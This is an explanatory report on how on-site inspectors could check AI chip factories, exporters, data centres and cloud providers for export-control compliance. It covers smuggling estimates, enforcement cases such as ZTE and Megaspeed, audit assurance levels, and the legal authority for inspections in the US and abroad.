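# On-site inspection of AI chip makers, exporters and cloud providers

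## What inspectors would check, and at which points in the chip supply chain

On-site inspection of the AI chip industry means sending people to the places where companies make, sell, house and rent out AI chips, to check whether those companies' reports are true. AI chips are processors that do the calculations for training and running AI models, and Nvidia's H100 is the one that others are usually compared with. Governments are interested in these chips because the largest AI models need thousands of them, and because a chip, unlike a dataset or an algorithm, is an object that someone can count, lock up or refuse to sell. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale, and most existing checks rely on documents that the companies fill in themselves.

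### Export controls and the measure of a chip

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. The rules cover export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer to a new holder within a foreign country. They also cover chips that foreign plants make with American technology, so American law can apply to a processor made in Taiwan that never enters the United States.

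Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient (the "end user") and the purpose (the "end use"). According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before BIS widened the rules in November 2026, an exporter of advanced AI chips needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery. An exporter therefore needed a licence to ship to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, but not to a Singaporean-owned company there. Checking whether a shipment needed a licence can therefore require finding out who owns the buyer, as well as where the chips were delivered.

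BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips are powerful enough to regulate. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. This agrees with Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), which equated a since-rescinded national import cap of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. A building's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP, and the November 2026 rule starts to restrict renting to Chinese companies at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. An inspector who knows the model and number of chips can calculate the total on the spot.

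Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100e as its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's.

### One chip from design to rental

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. It sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which prints many copies of the processor, called dies, on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant joins the dies to memory and tests the result. A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell builds the finished chips into computers and sells the computers, directly or through a distributor, to a company with a data centre. If that company is a cloud provider, it rents the computing power to customers who may be on another continent.

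The records change hands along with the chip, and so does the claim that needs testing.

| Stage | Claim an inspector would test | Evidence found there |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | "We ordered this many chips, and they perform as we declared." | Factory orders, technical specifications, sales records |
| Chip factory | "We made this many wafers of this design, for this designer." | Production logs, share of working dies per wafer, files on who owns the designer |
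| Packaging plant | "Every die that came in went out as a finished chip or as scrap." | Deliveries of dies and memory, test logs, scrap |
| Server maker | "These chips went into these servers, for these buyers." | Serial numbers of chips and servers, stock in the warehouse, shipping records |
| Distributor or exporter | "The buyer is who it claims to be and will keep the goods." | Contracts, payments, customs papers, the buyer's premises |
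| Data centre | "The servers are here and running." | The machines themselves, their serial numbers, power use |
| Cloud customer | "This customer used this much computing, for this purpose." | Identity and ownership checks, bills, chip-hours used |

Even the number of AI chips in existence is not public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, notes that companies do not disclose exact sales for most chip types and periods, so it estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue. A factory's production log would give inspectors a count instead of an estimate.

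Inspectors at a chip factory would need to check who each order is for, because an accurate wafer count does not reveal the real customer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes much of the Chinese company Huawei's AI chip output in 2024 and 2025 to a "die bank", a stock of dies that TSMC had made. Counting wafers at TSMC would not have been enough to expose this. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since tried to get manufacturers to ask who their orders are for. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out extra checks for chip factories and packaging firms.

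Even if every claim made earlier in the chain is true, a Chinese company can still get the computing power through a data centre at the end of it. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so an inspector could have learned who was using them only from the data centre's customer records or staff.

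### Three purposes, one of them with inspectors

Governments already send inspectors for only one purpose, enforcing export controls. BIS makes end-use checks, which are visits to a foreign buyer before or after shipment, and stations export control officers abroad to carry them out. According to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number of officers at just 11 during a congressional hearing in February 2026. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told the same hearing that chip smuggling "is going on" and that more money would pay for more officers. The officers also cover all the other goods that BIS controls.

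To enforce domestic AI rules, inspectors would instead need to check how much computing a company used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By rough arithmetic, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach that threshold in about a month, so an inspector who knew the number of chips and the hours they ran could test a developer's figure. Nobody does this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. A new president revoked the American reporting order in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, but these tests do not check how much computing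 was used in training.

The remaining purpose, verifying an agreement between states, is still only proposed, and Ansari describes the treaty proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. If two governments promised to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They think this could start immediately if inspectors had access. Finding out what the chips are computing is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but not rules about the computations inside data centres, which they expect to become verifiable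 after about five years of serious effort.

All three purposes call for much the same first step, a reliable count of chips and their owners. A government that wants to cheat on a treaty, however, is better equipped to thwart inspectors than a smuggler who has to deceive them during a visit of a few hours, because it has an intelligence service and can deny them visas.

### How many chips go missing

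Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the fullest public estimate of smuggling, puts the total that reached China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules then generally allowed.

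Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate channel and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the amount smuggled at both points. For diversion, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. It reduced that total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then divided by the share of smuggling it thinks becomes public, with a central guess of 25%. This gave about 530,000 H100e. For resale, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the chips each might sell in a year, between 200 and 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use a vendor. This gave about 700,000. Epoch then combined the two estimates in a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain input.

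The estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, which is a guess informed by tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for this rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. The Megaspeed chips may not be missing at all, since Epoch's model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them having gone to China. The combined range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than the range on either side alone. Because the two sides include some of the same deals, the real uncertainty is probably wider.

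The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, close to Epoch's 169,000. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch built its resale model on the CNAS one. Still, only a large error would make the problem small, since the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made at home.

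### What a visit adds to paperwork

The party under suspicion usually writes the paperwork. In the case that American prosecutors named Operation Gatekeeper, a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes how the network misstated the contents and destination on export papers, relabelled the chips with a nonexistent brand and classed them as generic computer parts. The documents could all agree with one another, but somebody who opened a box and knew what an H100 looks like would have seen that they misdescribed the contents.

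The Megaspeed case shows the value of counting chips on site. By November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The import records alone were consistent with a growing business, and only the physical count revealed the gap of 50,000. A visit also lets inspectors question people who have to answer. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) says that BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company together in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, though the two departments' joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed.

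Documents are useful for deciding where to inspect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This large a mismatch suggests that a lot of hardware moved without proper declaration, but it doesn't show which warehouses the hardware passed through.

Visits can also fail because smugglers prepare for them. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a finding by The Information that smugglers with notice of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators moved genuine labels onto dummy servers. If the host knows about a visit in advance and inspectors only read labels, they may learn little more than they would from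 the paperwork.

### Why factories are easier to watch

A handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them. A few dozen resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plant, could see nearly all the output there. Further down the chain, the number of places to visit grows quickly. Epoch AI cites a 2024 New York Times investigation that found nearly 100 stores in China claiming to sell restricted chips, and the grey market also includes sellers who are harder to find. The same few dozen inspectors, spread over the world's distributors and data centres, would see each one rarely. This imbalance is getting worse because more and more computing power has to be installed somewhere. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months.

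Scher and Thiergart draw the same conclusion for treaties. They would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites that may not look suspicious individually.

Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate, so inspectors could cover much of it by visiting those five. But the alleged diversions mostly went through small resellers, young cloud firms and front companies. Counting chips at the factory helps most with these, because it establishes the total that companies further down the supply chain have to account for.

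Inspecting plants would not have caught the chips in Epoch's estimate, which were ordinary products when they left the plant and were diverted later. American inspectors also cannot reach factories in China. That gap is small for now, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Ansari warns that it will not stay small, and that the period when so few plants make the world's AI chips may end before the technical tools for verifying a treaty are ready.

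### The money, and the risk of capture

An inspector or agency is captured when it serves the interests of the industry it inspects instead of its own mandate. Capture seldom requires a bribe. An inspector may hope for a later job at a firm they inspect, depend on its engineers to explain what the machines do, or come to like the people there.

Inspectors' independence is a central design question because the sums involved are so large. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 24 times the roughly $191 million a year that BIS has to enforce all export controls. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so diverting a $2.5 billion order could bring in more than $1 billion above that price. Because an honest report from a single visit can stop such an order, a friendly inspector is worth far more to a smuggler than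 any government will pay in salary. Law-abiding firms also have a financial incentive to overlook problems, though a weaker one. Nvidia, for example, had a commercial interest in continued sales to Megaspeed when it counted the company's servers.

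## Who could carry out the inspections

A government that wants AI chips inspected can send its own officers. It can also place a monitor in a company that has broken the rules, license private auditors, give public powers to a company's own employees, or set up an international inspectorate with other states. The most important difference is who can dismiss the inspector, because whoever holds that power can usually discourage an unwelcome report.

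| Inspector | Who appoints and dismisses | Who gets the report | What the inspector may demand | Skills needed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government officer | The agency | The agency, and prosecutors if it finds a crime | Whatever the law or an export licence allows; abroad, whatever the host government permits | Investigation, export law, recognising hardware | Too few visits, or political leaders drop the case |
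| Monitor | The court or agency that punished the company | That court or agency, often the company's board too | Whatever the settlement or order lists | Compliance law, tracing transactions, technical staff | Arrives after the damage; the threat behind the monitor runs out |
| Licensed private auditor | Usually the company, from an approved list | The company's board, sometimes a regulator | Whatever the contract or statute grants | Stock accounting, chip and network engineering | Softens findings to keep the client |
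| Employee with public powers | The company, with or without the agency's approval | The employer and the agency | Whatever the job already gives access to | Deep knowledge of the product | Gives in to the employer or stays silent |
| International inspector | The inspectorate, under rules its member states set | The inspectorate and its member states | Whatever the treaty grants | Hardware knowledge, languages, diplomacy | The host obstructs, or member states cannot agree to act |

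For AI chips, the most workable arrangement in the next few years is probably for government officers to make surprise visits, private auditors to do routine counts, and monitors to oversee companies already caught breaking the rules.

### Government officers

A government officer isn't paid by the inspected company and can hand evidence straight to a prosecutor. But BIS has few export control officers abroad. Officers also need to know the hardware, because someone trained to spot false invoices may not notice that a server is a dummy.

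Senior officials can reverse even good enforcement. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because it had lied to the US government. The ban forced ZTE to halt major operations. President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, then expressed support for the company, Reuters recounts. The Commerce Department lifted the ban that summer, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion. It is hard to know how much the president's support and the payment each influenced that decision, but inspectors had no power to make it.

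Governments could use officers at home as well as abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that regulators first require usage reports from the largest data centres and later inspect the sites. Inspectors would compare what they found with the reports, look for tampering and check that no chips were missing. Belfield would also make access to advanced chips depend on taking part. A company that refused an inspection would then risk losing its supply of chips, which is likely to worry it more than a fine.

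### Monitors, and what happened at ZTE

ZTE has had two monitors, one from a court and one from BIS, so its case is a useful precedent for dealing with a server maker or cloud provider caught smuggling chips.

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export American goods illegally to Iran, obstructing justice and lying to federal agents. A federal court in Texas put the company on three years' probation with a monitor. A year later ZTE admitted that it had misled the government about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018), it had rewarded them with bonuses. That led to the ban and a new settlement, under which BIS placed its own "special compliance coordinator" in the company for ten years.

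The *Superseding Settlement Agreement* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires ZTE to pay the coordinator but gives it little control over him. BIS chose him, and only BIS can remove him. ZTE may argue for his removal or object that a request is too burdensome, but BIS makes the final decision in both cases. Under the 2017 order, by contrast, ZTE was to propose three candidates to BIS for the auditor who would follow the court's monitor.

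The coordinator has access to all staff, records, systems and facilities related to export controls. He reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, at least every quarter in the first year and at least twice a year after that. He also took over the last six of nine required annual audits. Both sides expected him to need at least six regular staff, whom ZTE also pays. The company may not hire him or his staff until five years after the order ends. ZTE also agreed to let American officials check shipments in China without being bound by an understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries that would otherwise have applied.

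BIS picked Roscoe Howard for the post, a former US attorney for the District of Columbia who had tried more than 100 cases as a federal prosecutor. His experience was in law rather than telecoms engineering, so the technical work presumably falls to his staff. A monitor at a cloud provider would need people who can read server usage logs as well as contracts.

The threat of serious penalties also backed Howard's work. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) described the compliance team as one of three interlocking safeguards. The others were a suspended export ban, which BIS could bring back if ZTE broke the agreement, and $400 million of ZTE's money in escrow.

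Howard reports to BIS and ZTE rather than to the public, so the best evidence of how well this has worked comes from the court's monitor, whose term overlapped with his. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2022), Judge Ed Kinkeade wrote that ZTE would not have made much progress without that monitor. The company had begun with virtually no compliance programme. By 2022 the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled had one, although the judge doubted how effective the programmes were.

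Kinkeade also credited the monitor's team with discovering that ZTE had not punished the executives or withheld their bonuses. The settlement records only that ZTE notified BIS of its false statements. Both accounts could be true if the monitor's questions prompted ZTE to notify BIS.

ZTE cooperated better after the court extended its probation by two years in October 2018 and imposed a further $300 million penalty. Its cooperation declined again around March 2021, when a grand jury indicted the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey over alleged visa fraud. ZTE did not tell the court about the indictment. The monitor reported that ZTE had not set up compliance programmes at every subsidiary and affiliate, had not corrected improper exports of controlled goods, and was relying on untested or flawed compliance software. The Justice Department replied that it could not yet prove any of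 this and that Howard was the right person to review it.

The judge found that ZTE had taken part in the visa fraud, but he did not revoke its probation. One reason was that ZTE had already served five years and paid the maximum fine, and the law was unclear on whether he could take further action against it. He complained that this left such a company with "little to no incentive to comply". Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling* reported that the criminal case then ended, although the Commerce agreement stayed in force.

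Unlike the court, BIS can still threaten ZTE, because its suspended ban and the escrow run until 2028. ZTE (2026) still warns employees that Howard may audit the company through announced or unannounced visits. In December 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether ZTE had violated the agreement, in connection with alleged foreign bribery. The most recent act under investigation dated from 2018. This suggests that ten years is not an excessive term, though it isn't evidence that Howard missed anything.

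A monitor with the power to trigger an export ban could have similar influence over a large server maker, which can't do business without American chips. The monitor would have much less influence over a front company set up to place one order, because the owners could close it and register another before a court had chosen the monitor.

### Private auditors and the four levels of assurance

Private audit firms can hire specialists quickly and pay them market salaries. But the inspected company usually chooses and pays the audit firm, so the firm has a reason to avoid offending it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of AI developers disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit jobs and the industry. It also proposes that a separate body audit the auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation.

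They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can trust an audit.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system from outside, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | Available now |
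| AAL-2 | At least several months | Several systems in more depth, records of computing use, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and physical sites at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

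The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume large investments that had not yet begun. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors have to trust the company. At AAL-1 they largely accept what it tells them. At AAL-2 they gather most of their own evidence, but still assume that the parts they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they have access to almost everything, and somebody other than the audited company pays. Even then, a reader who believed the company would cheat whenever it could would not rely on the result where the stakes were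 very high.

At AI Assurance Level 4 (AAL-4), several independently chosen teams would inspect buildings at short notice and interview staff. They would also take hardware apart to look for tampering, even if this destroyed the samples, and pay whistleblowers who disclosed unaccounted-for computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part, to give the auditors legitimacy and access to secret information. One use they have in mind is verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

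These levels fit chip smuggling awkwardly because smuggling is deliberate deception, which only the upper levels are designed to catch. An auditor who accepted a company's list of servers could have approved the dummy machines that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. But a chip inspection doesn't need everything in AAL-4, which is infeasible today largely because it is hard to prove what computers have been calculating. Opening a random sample of servers without warning requires legal access and someone who knows what should be inside, and both are available now. It would therefore make sense to adopt AAL-4's surprise visits without waiting for the rest of that level to become feasible.

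Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. This rule would be valuable for chips. If a distributor refused to open its warehouse, the auditor would report the stock as unverified, and BIS could hold the next shipment.

### The AI audits now under way reach few chip companies

American lawmakers and companies have begun to adopt outside audits, but mostly for AI developers. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of these developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, provided for private bodies, designated by the state's attorney general, to certify AI models. Another 2025 California bill, AB 1405, provided for a state register in which AI auditors would have to enrol.

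None of these measures is designed to send anyone to a chip factory or an exporter. They cover a cloud provider only if it also develops AI, as Google does, and then the auditor examines the AI. The register would be the easiest to adapt, since its rules apply to auditors. A state could add a category for people qualified to count and identify chips.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator resembles a resident inspector in some ways, and could notice a change in a company's use of computing power long before an annual auditor would. However, these commitments are voluntary, and the companies can withdraw them.

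On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

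Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, signed the accord, as did Google, which rents out computing power. TSMC, the server makers and the distributors did not sign. Even at Nvidia, an auditor could check the controls on advanced AI without asking who bought the chips. To be useful against smuggling, the audit would have to cover sales records and include visits to buyers.

### Company employees with public powers, and what happened at Boeing

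A site's own employees may be its best-informed inspectors. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers carry out some of its certification work. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority. Boeing chose and paid them, and a few dozen FAA officials oversaw them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that, in a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with powers delegated by the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.

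The committee found pressure at both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees with delegated powers said they had experienced undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The agency no longer had enough staff to check the knowledge it relied on Boeing for, and the careers of the people with that knowledge depended on the company.

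Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals a manufacturer selects, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. In 2019 the agency had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. An expert panel found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that made retaliation less likely, but that opportunities for it remained. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors. This also lets the FAA compare the aircraft that Boeing passes with those its own inspectors examine.

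Chip companies already do similar work without government powers. Nvidia itself counted the servers at Megaspeed, for example, and few outsiders could have identified the hardware as quickly. Boeing's experience suggests delegating only tasks that a government officer can repeat, such as counting chips or recording serial numbers. That would exclude deciding whether a large customer is a front for someone else, which takes judgement and in which the seller's employees have an interest.

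Cloud companies raise the same problem. The revoked American reporting order relied on them to identify and report their customers' large training jobs. Ansari concludes that the order showed such reporting was workable, but that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if someone tried to evade the reporting. The providers have the necessary records, because they already track chip-hours for billing. A government officer could check a random sample of those bills against the machines.

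### An international inspectorate

If two rival states agree to limit AI, neither will trust the other's officers or any auditors the other has licensed. They could create an inspectorate that reports to both, or to a wider group of states. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would first test advanced AI and help governments develop common safeguards, then take on monitoring, and finally carry out trial inspections of data centres.

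Belfield proposes a separate agreement on chips to support the agency. States could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their AI regulation. Each chip would have a unique number and a recorded chain of owners, which auditors would check at random. Chip suppliers are easier to cover than nuclear ones because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear items that Belfield considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The states where those few chip suppliers operate would still have to join the agreement.

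Ansari argues that the inspectors' equipment should be designed to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, which is also how nuclear inspectors work. A broken seal gives the inspectors a reason to count the chips again and the other members a reason to demand an explanation, though it doesn't prove that chips have left a building. The inspectorate could do little more than report the breach, and its members would have to decide on any punishment.

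Belfield expects that such institutions may take years or decades to build. Until then, national officers and the auditors they license would have to carry out the inspections. An international agency could later recruit from them, and their records would give it a starting count of chips to check.

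## The legal right to enter and inspect, at home and abroad

An inspector may enter a building under a statute, a judge's warrant for that address, or the company's agreement, usually given in an export licence or sales contract. In a foreign country, the government there must also permit the visit. Inspectors often need more than one of these permissions. For example, a Malaysian data centre could promise BIS access in writing, but Malaysia could still refuse the officer a visa.

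### What BIS may inspect in the United States

BIS gets its enforcement powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the main list of them is in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*. BIS may demand records from anyone subject to the Act, subpoena witnesses, and inspect, search or seize controlled items. It may search a vehicle that it believes is carrying illegal exports. Its agents may also carry out end-use checks, execute warrants and make arrests.

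The list doesn't mention buildings, but under the previous export control law, the U.S. Code's *§ 4614. Enforcement* (2017) allowed officials to inspect the "premises, or property" of any person. A company could argue that Congress dropped this power in 2018. BIS could reply that a power to inspect chips is of little use unless its officers can go where the chips are. The courts do not seem to have settled the question.

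BIS's powers over records are clearer. Under BIS's *Part 762*, as it stood before the November 2026 rule amended it, companies involved in an export must keep their contracts, letters and accounts for five years. The period restarts if they learn that someone has re-exported or diverted the goods. BIS first asks a company in the United States to hand over its records voluntarily. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, and if that fails it can go to a federal court, which can punish further refusal as contempt. This may take a long time, but as soon as BIS asks for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without written permission.

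These rules suit guns better than AI chips. As of August 2026, BIS required exporters to record the serial number of every gun they shipped, but they had to keep chip serial numbers only if those already appeared in their records. For most goods other than guns, exporters did not have to keep warranty certificates, which might show where a server ended up. A data centre that buys chips in the United States and never exports them may have to keep few records.

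### A surprise visit to an American data centre

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Three Supreme Court cases largely determine what a BIS officer could do on arriving at a data centre.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm could refuse entry to a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, even though a statute allowed inspections without one. The Court also made the warrant easy to get. The agency only had to show that it had chosen the firm under a neutral plan, such as one that spread inspections across industries and regions. It didn't need evidence that the firm had broken a rule. A judge could issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

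Some industries have less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police search that found stolen cars in a Brooklyn junkyard, because junkyards were "closely regulated". It set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and it must need warrantless inspections to do so. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting when inspectors may come and what they may search.

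In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city ordinance that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The ordinance gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

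If BIS officers arrive unannounced at a data centre in Virginia and the manager lets them in, they can inspect whatever the manager has authority to show them. That may not include everything in the building, because many data centres rent locked cages to other companies. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house, and the same reasoning probably applies to a tenant's servers. If the officers have good evidence of smuggling, they can get an ordinary search warrant and don't need anyone's consent.

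The law is much less certain if BIS suspects nothing and only wants a routine count. With a warrant of the kind described in *Barlow's*, BIS could draw sites at random from a list of large data centres, but a judge might refuse to issue one because no statute clearly authorises the inspection. Congress had explicitly allowed the safety inspectors in *Barlow's* to enter workplaces, and the 2018 Act contains no such wording.

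Entering without any warrant would be harder still to defend. BIS could argue that AI chips are now heavily regulated by the federal government, as guns are, and that courts can still add to the list of closely regulated industries, as several federal appeals courts have done with commercial trucking. But most of what an American data centre does needs no export licence. And the 2018 Act doesn't limit how often BIS may inspect a site or what it may search there, so the Act would probably fail the third condition in *Burger* even if a court accepted the comparison with guns.

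Inspecting a cloud provider's customer files raises the same problem as inspecting hotel registers did in *Patel*. An officer could serve a subpoena at the door, but the provider could ask a judge to review it before complying. The Court suggested that police who suspected tampering could guard a hotel register in the meantime. Usage logs are harder to guard because an administrator may be able to alter them remotely.

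A cloud provider could also argue that its customers are outside BIS's authority. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS changed this position in November 2026, but its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places the new restrictions on overseas data centres, so it does little to strengthen BIS's claim to the customer files of a data centre in the United States.

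Congress could remove most of this uncertainty. Federal law requires gun dealers to have a licence and lets inspectors check their stock and records without a warrant, normally no more than once a year. A similar law could require anyone holding more than a set number of AI chips to register, and allow officers to count the chips and read their serial numbers during business hours. Because the law would define the inspection narrowly, it would have a much better chance of satisfying *Burger*.

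For now, BIS can most easily inspect chips without warning while they are being shipped. Customs officers don't need a warrant to open goods that are leaving the country. The U.S. Code also allows BIS to set up companies for undercover investigations. An agent posing as a buyer can lawfully enter a smuggler's warehouse by invitation, as long as the agent doesn't go beyond what the smuggler offers to show.

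### Abroad, the host government decides

American export rules still apply to a chip in another country, but American officers' power to search does not extend there. Under international law, a state may regulate some conduct abroad, but it may not send officials to enforce its rules on another state's territory without that state's consent. The 2018 Act accordingly allows BIS to investigate abroad only in ways "consistent with applicable law".

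The Fourth Amendment is seldom the obstacle to inspections abroad. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American drug agents. Even those agents had first obtained permission from the Mexican police.

BIS has a similar problem with foreign records. Its rules require some companies abroad to keep records and produce them on request, but BIS cannot send agents to collect them. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese buyer might therefore have to break either American or Chinese law. BIS can punish a refusal by cutting off future supplies, but that will not deter a front company that has already received its chips.

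A joint visit, like the one to Megaspeed in Singapore, pairs Americans who know the hardware with local officers who have the legal authority the Americans lack. The host government therefore knows about the inspection in advance and can stop it.

### End-use visits in China

The American and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on a procedure for end-use visits in an exchange of letters in April 2004. BIS sends its request to the Chinese ministry, which arranges the visit and sends an official along. BIS can therefore visit Chinese companies, but not unannounced, and the ministry can block a check by failing to schedule it. BIS made ZTE set this understanding aside in its 2018 settlement.

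That happened for more than two years, and in October 2022 BIS responded with a policy that penalised the buyer. If the host government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would start the process of adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes American exports to a company slower and more difficult. If the government still blocked the check after another 60 days, BIS would start the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence for many more goods, and BIS usually refuses it.

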